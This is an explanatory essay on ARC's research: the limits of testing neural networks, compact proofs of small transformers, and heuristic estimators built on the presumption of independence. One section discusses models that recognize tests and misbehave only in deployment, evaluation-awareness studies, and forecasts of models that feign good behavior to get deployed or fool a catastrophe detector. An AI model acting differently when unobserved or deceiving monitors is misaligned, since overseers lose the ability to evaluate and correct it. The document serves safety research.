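# Heuristic explanations of neural networks and guarantees about behavior on unseen inputs

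## What testing leaves open

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training process automatically adjusts the weights until the program's outputs score well on a set of examples. Nobody writes the network's rules by hand, and nobody can read them off the weights of a large network, so developers learn what a network does mostly by running it. A heuristic explanation is a proposed supplement to such testing. It is a formal account of why a particular network behaves as it does, from which a computer could calculate how the network will behave on inputs nobody has tried. The account might be as long as the network itself and unreadable to humans. The idea comes mainly from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organization that works on AI safety. Its appeal depends on how much ordinary testing leaves unsettled.

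### Networks, inputs and averages

A trained network is a function M of two arguments, the weights θ and an input x. Training adjusts θ, and afterwards only x changes. In a language model, x is text and the output is a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Theorists often prefer a simpler design, the multilayer perceptron, which multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, applies a fixed rule to each result (commonly replacing negative numbers with zero), and repeats this for several layers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives its main results for perceptrons 256 numbers wide with four hidden layers, or about 330,000 weights. The largest language models may have trillions.

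A claim about how a network behaves has to specify the inputs it covers. An input distribution does this by giving each possible input a probability. Sometimes the distribution can be defined exactly, as with the independent draws from a bell curve that Wu and colleagues feed their perceptrons, or with inputs from board games or formal mathematics. For a commercial chatbot, the distribution that matters is whatever its users will type, and nobody has a formula for that. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that such distributions often exist only as a large set of examples.

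The loss is a number that scores how bad one output is. The expected loss is its average over the input distribution, weighted by how likely each input is. If the loss is 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other, the expected loss is the probability of a catastrophe. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a "catastrophe detector" assigns the 1 or 0. The detector is a procedure for inspecting and labeling outputs, perhaps a team of language models told to look for anything suspicious. A sufficiently capable model might fool the detector, which is a serious problem of its own, but the arithmetic below assumes a perfect detector.

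The standard way to estimate an expected loss is by sampling, which means drawing N inputs at random, running the network on each, and averaging the losses. On average, the squared error of this estimate equals the variance of the loss on a single run divided by N. That formula does not include the network's size or the complexity of what it has learned, so sampling works even on systems that nobody understands. However, making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many runs.

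### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of its inputs, and a tester runs N independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^N. To find the largest p that the clean run leaves reasonably plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/N

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were above 3/N, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time, so 3/N is a 95% upper bound. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and drug regulators rely on it. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it gives an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a drug's trials.

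A million tests without a failure support an upper bound of three failures per million decisions. For a system that makes a billion decisions a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes three billion tests without a failure, and lowering it to one a year takes about 1.1 trillion.

The true rate may be far below the ceiling, or zero. In drug safety, the rule sometimes suggests that unobserved side effects are more common than they are. A tester who already had good reason to expect a tiny p could conclude more from the same million tests, but that reason would have to come from something other than the test record.

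Nor does sampling do better if the tester asks for a best estimate instead of a ceiling. When p is below 1/N, most samples contain no failure at all and yield an estimate of zero. The occasional sample that does contain one yields at least 1/N, which is too high. Wu and colleagues note the consequence: below that point, sampling is less accurate than always guessing zero. (ARC's attempts to estimate such rare failures by other means come later.)

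The assumption of independence also matters. A thousand test prompts written from one template may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials. In deployment, a billion decisions made by copies of one set of weights share the same flaws, so 3,000 failures a day is an average, and the failures could just as easily happen together.

### Three kinds of unseen input

Some untested inputs come from the same distribution the testers sampled. The 3/N bound applies fully to these, with no assumption about how the network works, because random sampling made the tested inputs representative.

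Other inputs were possible in testing but become more common in use. This is distribution shift, and the bound survives it only in a weakened form. Write D(x) for the probability of input x in testing and D′(x) for its probability in use, and suppose that the shift makes no input more than k times as likely as it was. Let F(x) be 1 where the network fails and 0 elsewhere. Then

failure rate in use = Σ D′(x)F(x) ≤ k · Σ D(x)F(x) = k · p

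so the ceiling rises from 3/N to 3k/N. If an epidemic or an election makes some unusual kind of request a thousand times as common, a million clean tests no longer rule out three failures per thousand, or three million a day at a billion decisions. That is the worst case, in which the shift favors exactly the inputs that cause failures. Whether it does depends on why the network fails when it fails, and the test record contains nothing about that. In *Returning to ARC* the theorist Paul Christiano puts the difficulty in just these terms: since people do not know why a network works, they do not know which changes in its inputs might stop it working. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives this as the main reason to care about failures too rare to show up in samples, since a shift can make them common.

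Like testing, training can miss rare events. Wu and colleagues describe a dangerous event so rare that ordinary training never samples it. Training then does not adjust the model to account for the event, however harmful it would be.

The tested distribution gives some situations no weight at all. For these, k has no finite value, and no number of tests yields any bound. Hilton's example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers in 2026 can add prompts with a false date to the tested distribution, but they cannot supply the news, prices and software of 2032, and a model might respond to any of these.

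Neural networks often handle situations unlike the ones in their tests, and most engineering relies on the assumption that they will. Random sampling does nothing to justify this assumption, and ARC's researchers make it a rule not to accept it.

### Models that can recognize a test

A flood or a change in fashion shifts a model's inputs independently of where the model is weak, but a model's own behavior may also depend on whether it is being tested. If a model misbehaves only on inputs that its internal computation marks as real use, its failure rate on test inputs is zero, and no number of tests will reveal the misbehavior. The 3/N bound remains correct, but it applies only to the failure rate in tests.

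A model can pass testing and misbehave in deployment even if it can't reliably tell the two apart. Suppose it misbehaves exactly when the signs of real use are overwhelming, and that such signs appear in one test in ten million and one real interaction in a thousand. A million tests then have about a 90% chance of showing no misbehavior, but a deployed system making a billion decisions a day misbehaves a million times daily. In the terms of the previous calculation, this is a shift with k equal to 10,000 toward exactly the inputs that cause harm.

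Christiano describes two ways in which training could produce such a model. Penalizing bad behavior in training environments may produce a model that still pursues reward and has only become better at avoiding penalties. Alternatively, a capable model may acquire ambitious goals of its own. Its best strategy would then be to look well-behaved in every evaluation so that it is deployed widely, and further training would reinforce this appearance. Both are forecasts about more capable systems, and he thinks it quite possible that developers will end up with one or the other.

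There is strong evidence that current models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked twelve models questions about them, such as whether the interaction came from a benchmark or a production setting. For each model, they searched for the combination of up to five questions that best separated the two kinds of transcript. They measured this separation by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and in each commercial family the newest model beat its predecessors.

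The researchers acknowledge limits to what they measured. They asked the models directly, which probably draws out more than a model would notice unprompted, and they had to assume that the models answered honestly. Their real-use transcripts came from public sources, which may not resemble any company's traffic. An AUROC also averages over easy and hard cases, so it does not show how often a test looks like unmistakable real use to a model, and the calculation above depends on that figure.

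The evidence is mixed on whether models act on their recognition of a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of twenty-five models differed by more than 1 percent in how often they complied with requests depending on the apparent context. It also cites a study in which models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers changed safety-relevant behavior by altering the internal signals associated with test recognition.

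Watching for models that mention being tested is a weak safeguard. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model Beam remarks on being tested in safety evaluations and in ordinary traffic, and cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports this caution. In all six models it examined, a simple classifier reading the internal activations could separate test prompts from deployment prompts. There is thus good evidence that today's models recognize tests, but the effect of this recognition on their behavior is inconsistent. That inconsistency was itself observed in tests, so the finding is only as reliable as those tests.

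### The Alignment Research Center

ARC says its mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests. It describes its present work as producing formal explanations of neural network behavior, with the nearer goal of estimating a network's average output more efficiently than sampling does. ARC received money for the 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues from the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund at £27 million, of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI. Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers, so some of the companies whose systems this research might one day be used to judge are helping to pay for it. Christiano, a co-author of the 2022 paper that introduced much of the theory, returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and Jacob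 Hilton remained vice president of research. Christiano gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems surpass people broadly enough to make the work obsolete. He defends the project as a backup in case current methods fail.

### The question of a steward

Testing is hardest for a steward, an AI system entrusted with running much of a civilization's affairs for people's benefit. A steward would make an enormous number of decisions, and these would change the world its later inputs came from, so its own success would cause distribution shift. Nobody could test it in the role at full scale, and a system capable of filling the role could presumably tell a test from the real thing. What failure rate would be tolerable and what evidence would establish it are questions for later.

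Testing also leaves open what counts as failure. A loss function has to score outcomes, and *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC has spent little time on where the score should come from, calling this the most neglected part of the agenda. The essay highlights the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good. A steward that did only the second could score very well for years.

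People who trust an official with great power usually rely on more than the official's record. They also have some idea of why the official acted well and whether that reason will hold when circumstances change. Nobody yet has that kind of knowledge about a neural network in a form that anyone could check. What would people have to know about such a system before they could reasonably trust it with similar power?

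## Proofs about small networks and why they loosen as networks grow

A provable guarantee is a bound on a network's behavior that follows logically from its weights, so it holds regardless of what the unexamined parts of the network do. For example, one might prove that a network answers correctly on at least 95% of its input distribution.

In principle, we can always prove how accurate a network is by running it on every possible input and counting the right answers. A much shorter proof has to use the network's internal structure, because if it treats the network as a closed box, any untried input could be the exception. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) puts the worst case for a closed-box proof at about as many runs as there are inputs, and for text that number multiplies with every added word.

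### A transformer that picks the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for such shorter proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, with funding from ARC. They chose a network small enough that they could still check every input. It is a one-layer transformer with 8,320 weights, a small version of the design behind today's language models. In a transformer, a step called attention computes what share each item in the input contributes to the output. The network was given four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the correct answer was the largest of them. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, all equally likely. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%.

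They then reverse-engineered the networks, which is known as mechanistic interpretability. On average, each number got about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The rest of the layer mostly copied the attended numbers to the output. The order of the four numbers hardly mattered, and switching off the part of the attention that depended on order did not change the accuracy.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a computation C that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is a general argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy:

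C(M′) ≤ accuracy of M′, for every network M′ of this design

Running C on a particular network then proves a bound for that network, and the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. The researchers used their explanation of the network to choose C. If that explanation is mistaken, the bound may be too low to be useful, but it is still true because the inequality holds for all weights.

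The team built 102 proof strategies. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operation counts rounded to powers of two.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial ("at least 0%") | none | 0% |
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with cruder handling of sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
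| Quadratic treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The cubic proof is named for the computation it requires, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It checks only simple inputs, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the sequence, and one other. It assumes the least favorable order for each. These checks are enough because, with this design, the network is right on a sequence if it is right on every simple input that uses only the sequence's numbers and keeps its largest and last.

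The sub-cubic proofs avoid even that by grouping all the numbers well below the maximum and assuming that the network copies each of them as badly as the worst one in the group. This can work only because the network puts so little attention on those numbers.

The reduction in computation grows with the size of the problem. For networks that pick the largest of twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which the researchers estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

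Sampling still gives a better estimate of average accuracy, and it put the twenty-number networks at 99.5%, far above the proven lower bound. But the proof's computation counts the kinds of input on which the network is certain to be right, and those answers stay right under any distribution shift. The rule of three from the previous section gives no such guarantee.

### What the trade-off measures

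Between the two extremes, shorter proofs gave looser bounds. Gross and colleagues use this trade-off to measure how well someone understands a network. For each proof, they estimated how many numbers a person would still have to find by observation if the proof's assumptions about structure were right. Brute force left about a billion, the cubic proof about 16,000, and the sub-cubic proofs between 4,000 and 8,000. For proofs of the same length, the bounds were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, although in the clearest case this accounted for only about 40% of the variation between networks. The copying step was the only component they could not shorten. They suspect this is partly because they knew that the network copied but not how its weights did so.

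*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes standards for judging explanations of neural networks, accepts compact proofs as a way to score accuracy and simplicity together. A harder test for these proofs is to distinguish between two published explanations of the same networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to take two of the 120 ways to reorder five objects and name the reordering that results from combining them. An earlier team had explained such networks by identifying blocks of reorderings that individual neurons treat alike. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found a further symmetry that links the neurons to one another.

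The researchers turned both explanations into proofs. For each explanation, they built an idealized network that follows it exactly and computed the margin by which the right answer beats the runner-up. Then they bounded how much the real network's outputs could differ from the idealized ones. Wherever the margin exceeds the largest possible difference, the real network must be right. The older explanation gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network. The new one gave a bound of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time that brute force took. It also gave a bound of 0% for roughly half the networks, and the researchers found that many of these departed from the explanation in identifiable ways.

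In the slides *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability*, Jason Gross equates a failure to shorten a proof with a lack of understanding. The paper on group operations, which he co-authored, is more cautious. It treats a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation but a poor bound as only weak evidence against one, since whoever turns an informal explanation into a proof may be needlessly pessimistic. The cautious reading is safer because a bound can also fail when there is nothing left to understand.

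### How small errors become large ones

An explanation of a network never fits exactly. Suppose we write a weight matrix A as a simple pattern A₀ plus a leftover E with no visible pattern. In the network that picks the largest number, the attention scores are a product of four such matrices. Expanding the product gives sixteen terms, and fifteen of them contain at least one leftover.

Each leftover may be tiny, but the prover has to bound their combined effect. A sum of a hundred leftovers, each of size ε, is typically about 10ε if their signs are unrelated, but 100ε if they all have the same sign. A prover who knows nothing about the signs must use 100ε, which is ten times the typical size. The next multiplication can inflate the bound by another factor of ten, so four such steps can overstate the error ten-thousandfold.

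Slides from a talk on the max-of-four work, hosted by the Topos Institute (2024), give figures for one such product in a one-layer network. The largest difference between two entries in the same row limits how much the error can affect the outcome. Computed exactly, this difference is about 1.8. Applying a worst-case bound to part of the product gives about 5.7, and applying one at every multiplication gives about 97. Gross and colleagues found that simplifying each table separately in this way gave only a trivial accuracy bound.

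Depth makes matters worse. If layer l can stretch any difference in its input by a factor of at most K, the error bound after that layer is

ε(l) ≤ K · ε(l−1) + new error at layer l

If K is 2, a small error can grow about a billionfold over thirty layers. The real error may shrink from layer to layer, but the prover cannot rely on that without showing why. Developers could train networks to have a small K, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* reports that this reduces accuracy and still produces certificates too weak to justify the lost accuracy.

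ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that it is hard to prove the leftovers don't line up, because it is hard to prove an absence of structure. The digits of π look random, and the natural guess is that a tenth of them are zeros, but nobody has proved it. The outputs of certain cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data into short codes, also behave like random numbers, and a proof that they do seems out of reach. On the day it welcomed the paper it had funded, ARC published its conclusion that provable guarantees are unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks.

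The comparison with π is imperfect because a network with finitely many inputs always has a brute-force proof, so the difficulty is finding a short one. Better interpretability will tighten the bounds if the unexplained parts of a real network contain undiscovered structure, but not if they are noise. Gross and colleagues allow for both possibilities. They describe the challenges in writing proofs as challenges in understanding networks, but they also speculate that often no short explanation exists for why random errors don't accumulate. One remedy they suggest is to replace worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical case.

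### An estimate for the same kind of network

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, tried that remedy while visiting ARC. His network had the same design but received ten different numbers instead of four, and he estimated its "soft accuracy", the average probability it gave to the right answer. For each possible largest number, his method tracks how attention scores and outputs are spread across the inputs, storing each spread as ten averages. Where two quantities meet and he has no reason to think them related, he combines them as if they were independent. (The next section takes up the reasoning behind that step.)

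The estimate for a thoroughly trained network was 0.99992, and the true value was 0.99990. The cubic proof for ten-number networks of the same size guarantees 91.4%. The estimate and the guarantee measure slightly different things, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

Wu then added random noise to all the weights, which produced networks of varying quality, and compared his estimates with the true values for 100 of them. The estimates followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Overestimates are the unsafe kind of error here, and a proof rules them out. Wu also suspects that his estimate relies on more detail than a good explanation should need. The estimate is useful here mainly because it shows how much of the proof's looseness comes from guarding against coincidences that do not occur.

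### How large a network the proofs have reached

Later work has extended compact proofs to new components and then to larger networks, with weaker results at each step. Gross's original network lacked the multilayer perceptrons that make up much of a normal transformer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, supplied that piece for a one-layer network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 59. They found that its 512 neurons act like thin rectangles under a curve, and that their sum approximates an integral:

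∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a+b−c))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, φ runs over a full circle, and k is one of a handful of frequencies. The right-hand side is largest when the candidate answer c equals a + b, so the neurons' total favors the correct answer. The error of such an approximation has a standard bound, so the researchers could bound the neurons' output on all inputs without trying each pair. They counted a bound as meaningful if it proved that the relative error was below 100%, which is a low bar.

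These proofs all required a person to analyze a particular network by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) sketches a way to automate this, with a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe the first network's activations, across many layers at once, as combinations of a limited set of features. The paper tries the recipe on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. The resulting bound is worthless for the whole model but not for a single perceptron layer, where most of the looseness comes from several features acting on the same neuron. Penalizing this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80% and increased the crosscoder's own error by 20%.

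Researchers who report results on larger models have narrowed their claims. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) used an automatic solver to check a small circuit that handles quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. To do this, he removed the model's normalization steps, replaced the relevant attention components with short programs and adjusted how their results were read out. The solver confirmed the circuit's behavior on 1,280 prompts and under any small disturbance of the final activations. Running the prompts could not have shown that the behavior holds under such disturbances. Somani says the guarantee covers the rebuilt model, not the original.

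*BlockCert* (2025) combines certificates for the separate blocks of the language model TinyLlama into one for the whole model. The rule for combining them has a machine-checked proof, but the error figures it uses are measured, so the result has the same limits as testing. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves how attention behaves in a neighborhood around a single input, and demonstrates this for up to four layers in an artificial transformer.

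This line of work has produced meaningful guarantees about a whole network's accuracy on all its inputs only for one-layer networks that solve mathematical puzzles. The best commercial models may have millions of times as many weights as the largest of these networks.

### Guaranteed safe AI

ARC responds to loose bounds by no longer requiring proof. Other researchers still require it and propose building systems that can meet the requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and others, sets out three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states the property people want the system to have. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. For a system that operates a dam's gates, the world model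 might cover rainfall and water flow, and the specification might be that the reservoir never overflows.

ARC's objection applies to the verifier, whose bound will be too loose to use if the system is a large neural network. One way around this is to verify something other than the network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists research on extracting what a network has learned into ordinary code, which existing tools can verify, and on assembling systems from smaller verified parts. It also describes a drawback, which is that a system restricted to verifiable code would lose abilities that people can't write down as algorithms. A physicist, for example, could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket, but not the one by which she recognizes her mother's face. It is unclear how much of a modern language model's competence would survive.

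The world model raises a separate problem, since a guarantee about a model of the dam covers the real dam only as far as the model is right. The proposal anticipates this. It asks that the world model include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than could actually happen. It adds that the model need not describe the whole world, only as much as the specification and the setting require. For a dam this seems workable. For a system whose actions affect markets or public opinion, a model generous enough to include every possible human reaction would leave the verifier with the prover's old problem: so many unlikely combinations to guard against that no useful action could pass. (Writing a specification for something as broad as human welfare is a further difficulty, which a later section takes up.)

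The Singapore Consensus includes such models among its priorities but says that they remain challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn them from experience, refining a predictive model while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyze. It cites work in which researchers could measure the error of the simplified version. But if the measurements come only from situations the agent has already met, they don't guarantee that the simplified version is accurate in new ones.

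## Heuristic arguments and the presumption of independence

In his estimate for the ten-number network, Gabriel Wu treated quantities as independent unless he had a reason not to, which is not allowed in a proof. A single logic gate can show how this works and how it can go wrong.

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both of its input bits are 1. Suppose each input is 1 half the time and we know nothing else about them. We then estimate the probability that the gate outputs 1 as 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If we later find that both inputs come from the same bit, the output equals that bit, so the estimate rises to 1/2. The first estimate was calculated correctly and was our best guess from what we had noticed at the time.

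If we know only that each of an AND gate's two inputs is 1 half the time, we can prove only that the probability of the output being 1 is between 0 and 1/2. With k such inputs, the provable range is still 0 to 1/2, while multiplying the probabilities as if the inputs were independent gives 2^−k.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call this default the presumption of independence. If we have estimates for X and Y but know nothing about how they are related, we take

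E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

where E stands for the average, and we revise the estimate if we later notice a relation. A heuristic argument is a derivation that uses this default where it has to and is otherwise as strict as a proof.

The presumption of independence can fail even in very small circuits. Christiano and his co-authors give an example with three input bits, in which two AND gates share an input and feed a gate that outputs 1 when they differ. Multiplying probabilities at every gate gives a 30/64, or 47%, chance that the circuit outputs 1, but the true chance is 25%.

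Mathematicians have long reasoned this way, and the paper credits Terence Tao with stating the rule in nearly the same form in 2012. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), lists earlier uses on random logic puzzles and on the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid. ARC wants to turn this kind of reasoning into an algorithm.

### Twin primes below a million

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody can prove how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but we can estimate the number of pairs below a million by presuming that the primality of x is independent of the primality of x + 2. The prime number theorem implies that a number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, which is one in fourteen near a million. Under independence, the chance that both are prime is about 1/ln²x, and adding this up over every x below a million gives about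 6,250 pairs.

But x and x + 2 are not independent, since if one is odd, so is the other. Presuming independence gives a chance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 that both are odd, but the true chance is 1/2. The same error occurred in the AND gate example, and correcting it here doubles the estimate.

Larger primes pull the other way. For an odd prime p, the default takes (1 − 1/p)² as the chance that p divides neither number. But x and x + 2 leave different remainders when we divide them by p, so x has to avoid two of the p possible remainders, which has probability 1 − 2/p. The correction is therefore

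(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

which is 3/4 for p = 3 and gets closer to 1 as p grows.

| Relation taken into account | Multiply by | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,247 |
| Both numbers are odd | 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 8,541 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | 0.966 | 8,248 |

A direct count gives 8,169 pairs, so the final estimate of 8,248 is about 1% too high. If we also presume that the pairs occur independently, the count should typically differ from the estimate by about the square root of 8,248, or 91. The actual difference is 79, so we have no reason to look for another correction.

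### Defeasible, probable and proved

The same calculation applied to consecutive numbers, x and x + 1, again predicts about 6,250 prime pairs below a million. It also gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many. That probability drops to 0 once we notice that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Heuristic arguments are defeasible, meaning that a new consideration can overturn the conclusion even if nobody made a mistake in reaching it.

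Christiano and colleagues note that the 100% covered only the uncertainty due to chance, which is the probability that the conclusion fails if the primes behave as the default assumes. It left out the possibility that the default was wrong. So conclusions with a heuristic probability of 99% need not hold 99 times in 100. A correct proof leaves no uncertainty of either kind.

In their treatment of Fermat's last theorem, revisions to the heuristic estimate vary widely in size. The theorem, now proved, says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Presuming that sums of two fourth powers and single fourth powers fall independently among the integers gives an estimated 2.8% chance of a solution for n = 4. Checking one small case lowers this to 2.3%, and discounting solutions that are just multiples of smaller ones lowers it to 1.4%. Allowing for how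 the powers cluster then raises it to 1.7%, and allowing for their remainders on division by 5 raises it to 2.2%. A solution remains unlikely after every revision.

For n = 3, the same reasoning gives probability 1 that a solution exists, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. A search of that range finds none, which should happen only about 5% of the time. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Careful analysis shows that every large solution arises this way from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the probability falls from 1 to 0.

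For the similar equation a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the heuristic predicts infinitely many solutions in positive integers, very thinly spread. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there are none, but Noam Elkies found one in 1988. The smallest has d = 422,481.

A heuristic conclusion also differs from one that testing shows is probably true. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, we have strong evidence that it nearly always does. Christiano and colleagues concede that this evidence is more convincing than a heuristic estimate, because no overlooked relation can undo it. But the test doesn't explain why the circuit outputs 1, and it would work just as well on a circuit that someone had deliberately scrambled to hide its workings.

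The two kinds of reasoning also treat new data differently. Suppose we want the sum of 2²⁵⁶ numbers, and a thousand randomly chosen ones all turn out to be 7. Reasoning from the sample, we would infer that the rest are probably 7 too and estimate the total at 7 × 2²⁵⁶. A purely deductive estimator corrects only the thousand terms it has seen, which barely changes its estimate. ARC wants a deductive estimator because such an estimator never assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones already checked.

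A pool table shows what this approach can miss. Fifteen frictionless balls start at random places on the left half, each moving at one meter per second in a random direction. Their positions and velocities take 60 numbers to describe, and the joint distribution of those numbers soon becomes too complicated to track. If we presume that different balls are independent, we need to track only the distribution of one typical ball's position and velocity. The estimated chance that most of the balls are on the left after 20 seconds is then almost exactly 50%.

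But all fifteen balls might start moving almost straight up and down in separate lanes, so that by time t none has collided with another or left the left half. The chance of this shrinks only as 1/t¹⁵, while the leftward bias in the heuristic estimate shrinks exponentially. After long enough, nearly all of the real bias therefore comes from this case, which the estimate ignores. The presumption of independence can thus be badly wrong about a rare outcome even when it is right about the ordinary one, which is a reason to worry about using it to estimate rare failures.

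### What a general estimator would have to do

A proof verifier is a program that reads a statement and a proposed proof, then accepts or rejects the proof. Christiano and colleagues propose a counterpart called a heuristic estimator. It reads a formal expression Y for some number and a set Π of arguments about Y, then returns a best guess, G(Y | Π). It does not look for arguments itself, and if Π is empty it returns a default guess.

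They want G to meet six conditions:

- G(c | Π) = c for any constant c.
- G(aX + bY | Π) = a · G(X | Π) + b · G(Y | Π) for any constants a and b.
- Anyone who has a proof that Y is at least 0 can turn it into an argument, and once Π contains that argument, G(Y | Π) is never negative.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments does not change it either.
- If Π gives no reason to think that X and Y are related, G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π) · G(Y | Π).

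The conditions on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason".

A simple estimator that breaks these rules is one that uses only proven bounds and guesses their midpoint. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. Then AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) all lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator assigns 1/2 to each, for a total of 2. But the four products always add up to 1, because exactly one of them is 1 and the rest are 0.

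In 2022 the researchers knew of no estimator that met all six conditions. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, carries averages and correlations through a calculation and sets to zero any that it does not track. (Wu and colleagues have since estimated the output of wide random perceptrons in this general spirit.) It breaks the rule about proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0 and variance 1, and that the correlation is 0.9 between X and Y and between Y and Z. Nobody has calculated the correlation between X and Z. Expanding the square gives

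E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2 · E[XZ] = −1.2 + 2 · E[XZ]

Setting E[XZ] to zero makes the average of a square negative, which is impossible. Since X and Z both follow Y closely, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is a better guess, and it makes the average 0.42, which is possible. For pairs of variables, this fix takes only moderate extra computation. For larger groups, the researchers knew of no fix that avoided an exponential slowdown.

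They deliberately left out one attractive condition, that each new argument should bring the estimate closer to the truth, because a correct observation can make the estimate worse. In the twin primes example, noticing only that x and x + 2 are both odd moves the estimate from 6,247 to 12,494, which more than doubles the error. Someone who chose which corrections to mention could therefore mislead an estimator using only true statements.

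Letting an opponent reply does not solve this. In one example, each term of an infinite sum is positive with probability 1/3 or negative with probability 2/3, and the positive terms are twice as large. The terms shrink fast enough that the true total is almost certainly finite. Two debaters take turns, one revealing positive terms and the other negative ones. Each positive term outweighs the negative term revealed in reply, so the estimate grows without limit.

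The researchers suspect that this is possible only for badly behaved quantities, but they conclude that anyone judging heuristic arguments needs to know how the arguments were selected. Outsiders might find it hard to learn how they were selected if a company supplied the explanation of its own model.

It is also uncertain how widely such arguments apply. The researchers sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, though they advise against taking the figure too seriously. Without a working estimator, nobody can check how often the same people would find an equally convincing argument for a false statement.

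### Errors that nobody could have predicted

Two years later, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a further condition, the principle of unpredictable errors. An estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any that it could predict.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before calculating any digits, we treat the values 0 to 9 as equally likely, so we guess 4.5 for each digit and 20 × 4.5 = 90 for the sum. The sixth digit of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and that of √102 is 4, which lowers it back to 90. Once we have calculated all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78. Before calculating each digit, we could not have predicted whether it would raise or lower the estimate.

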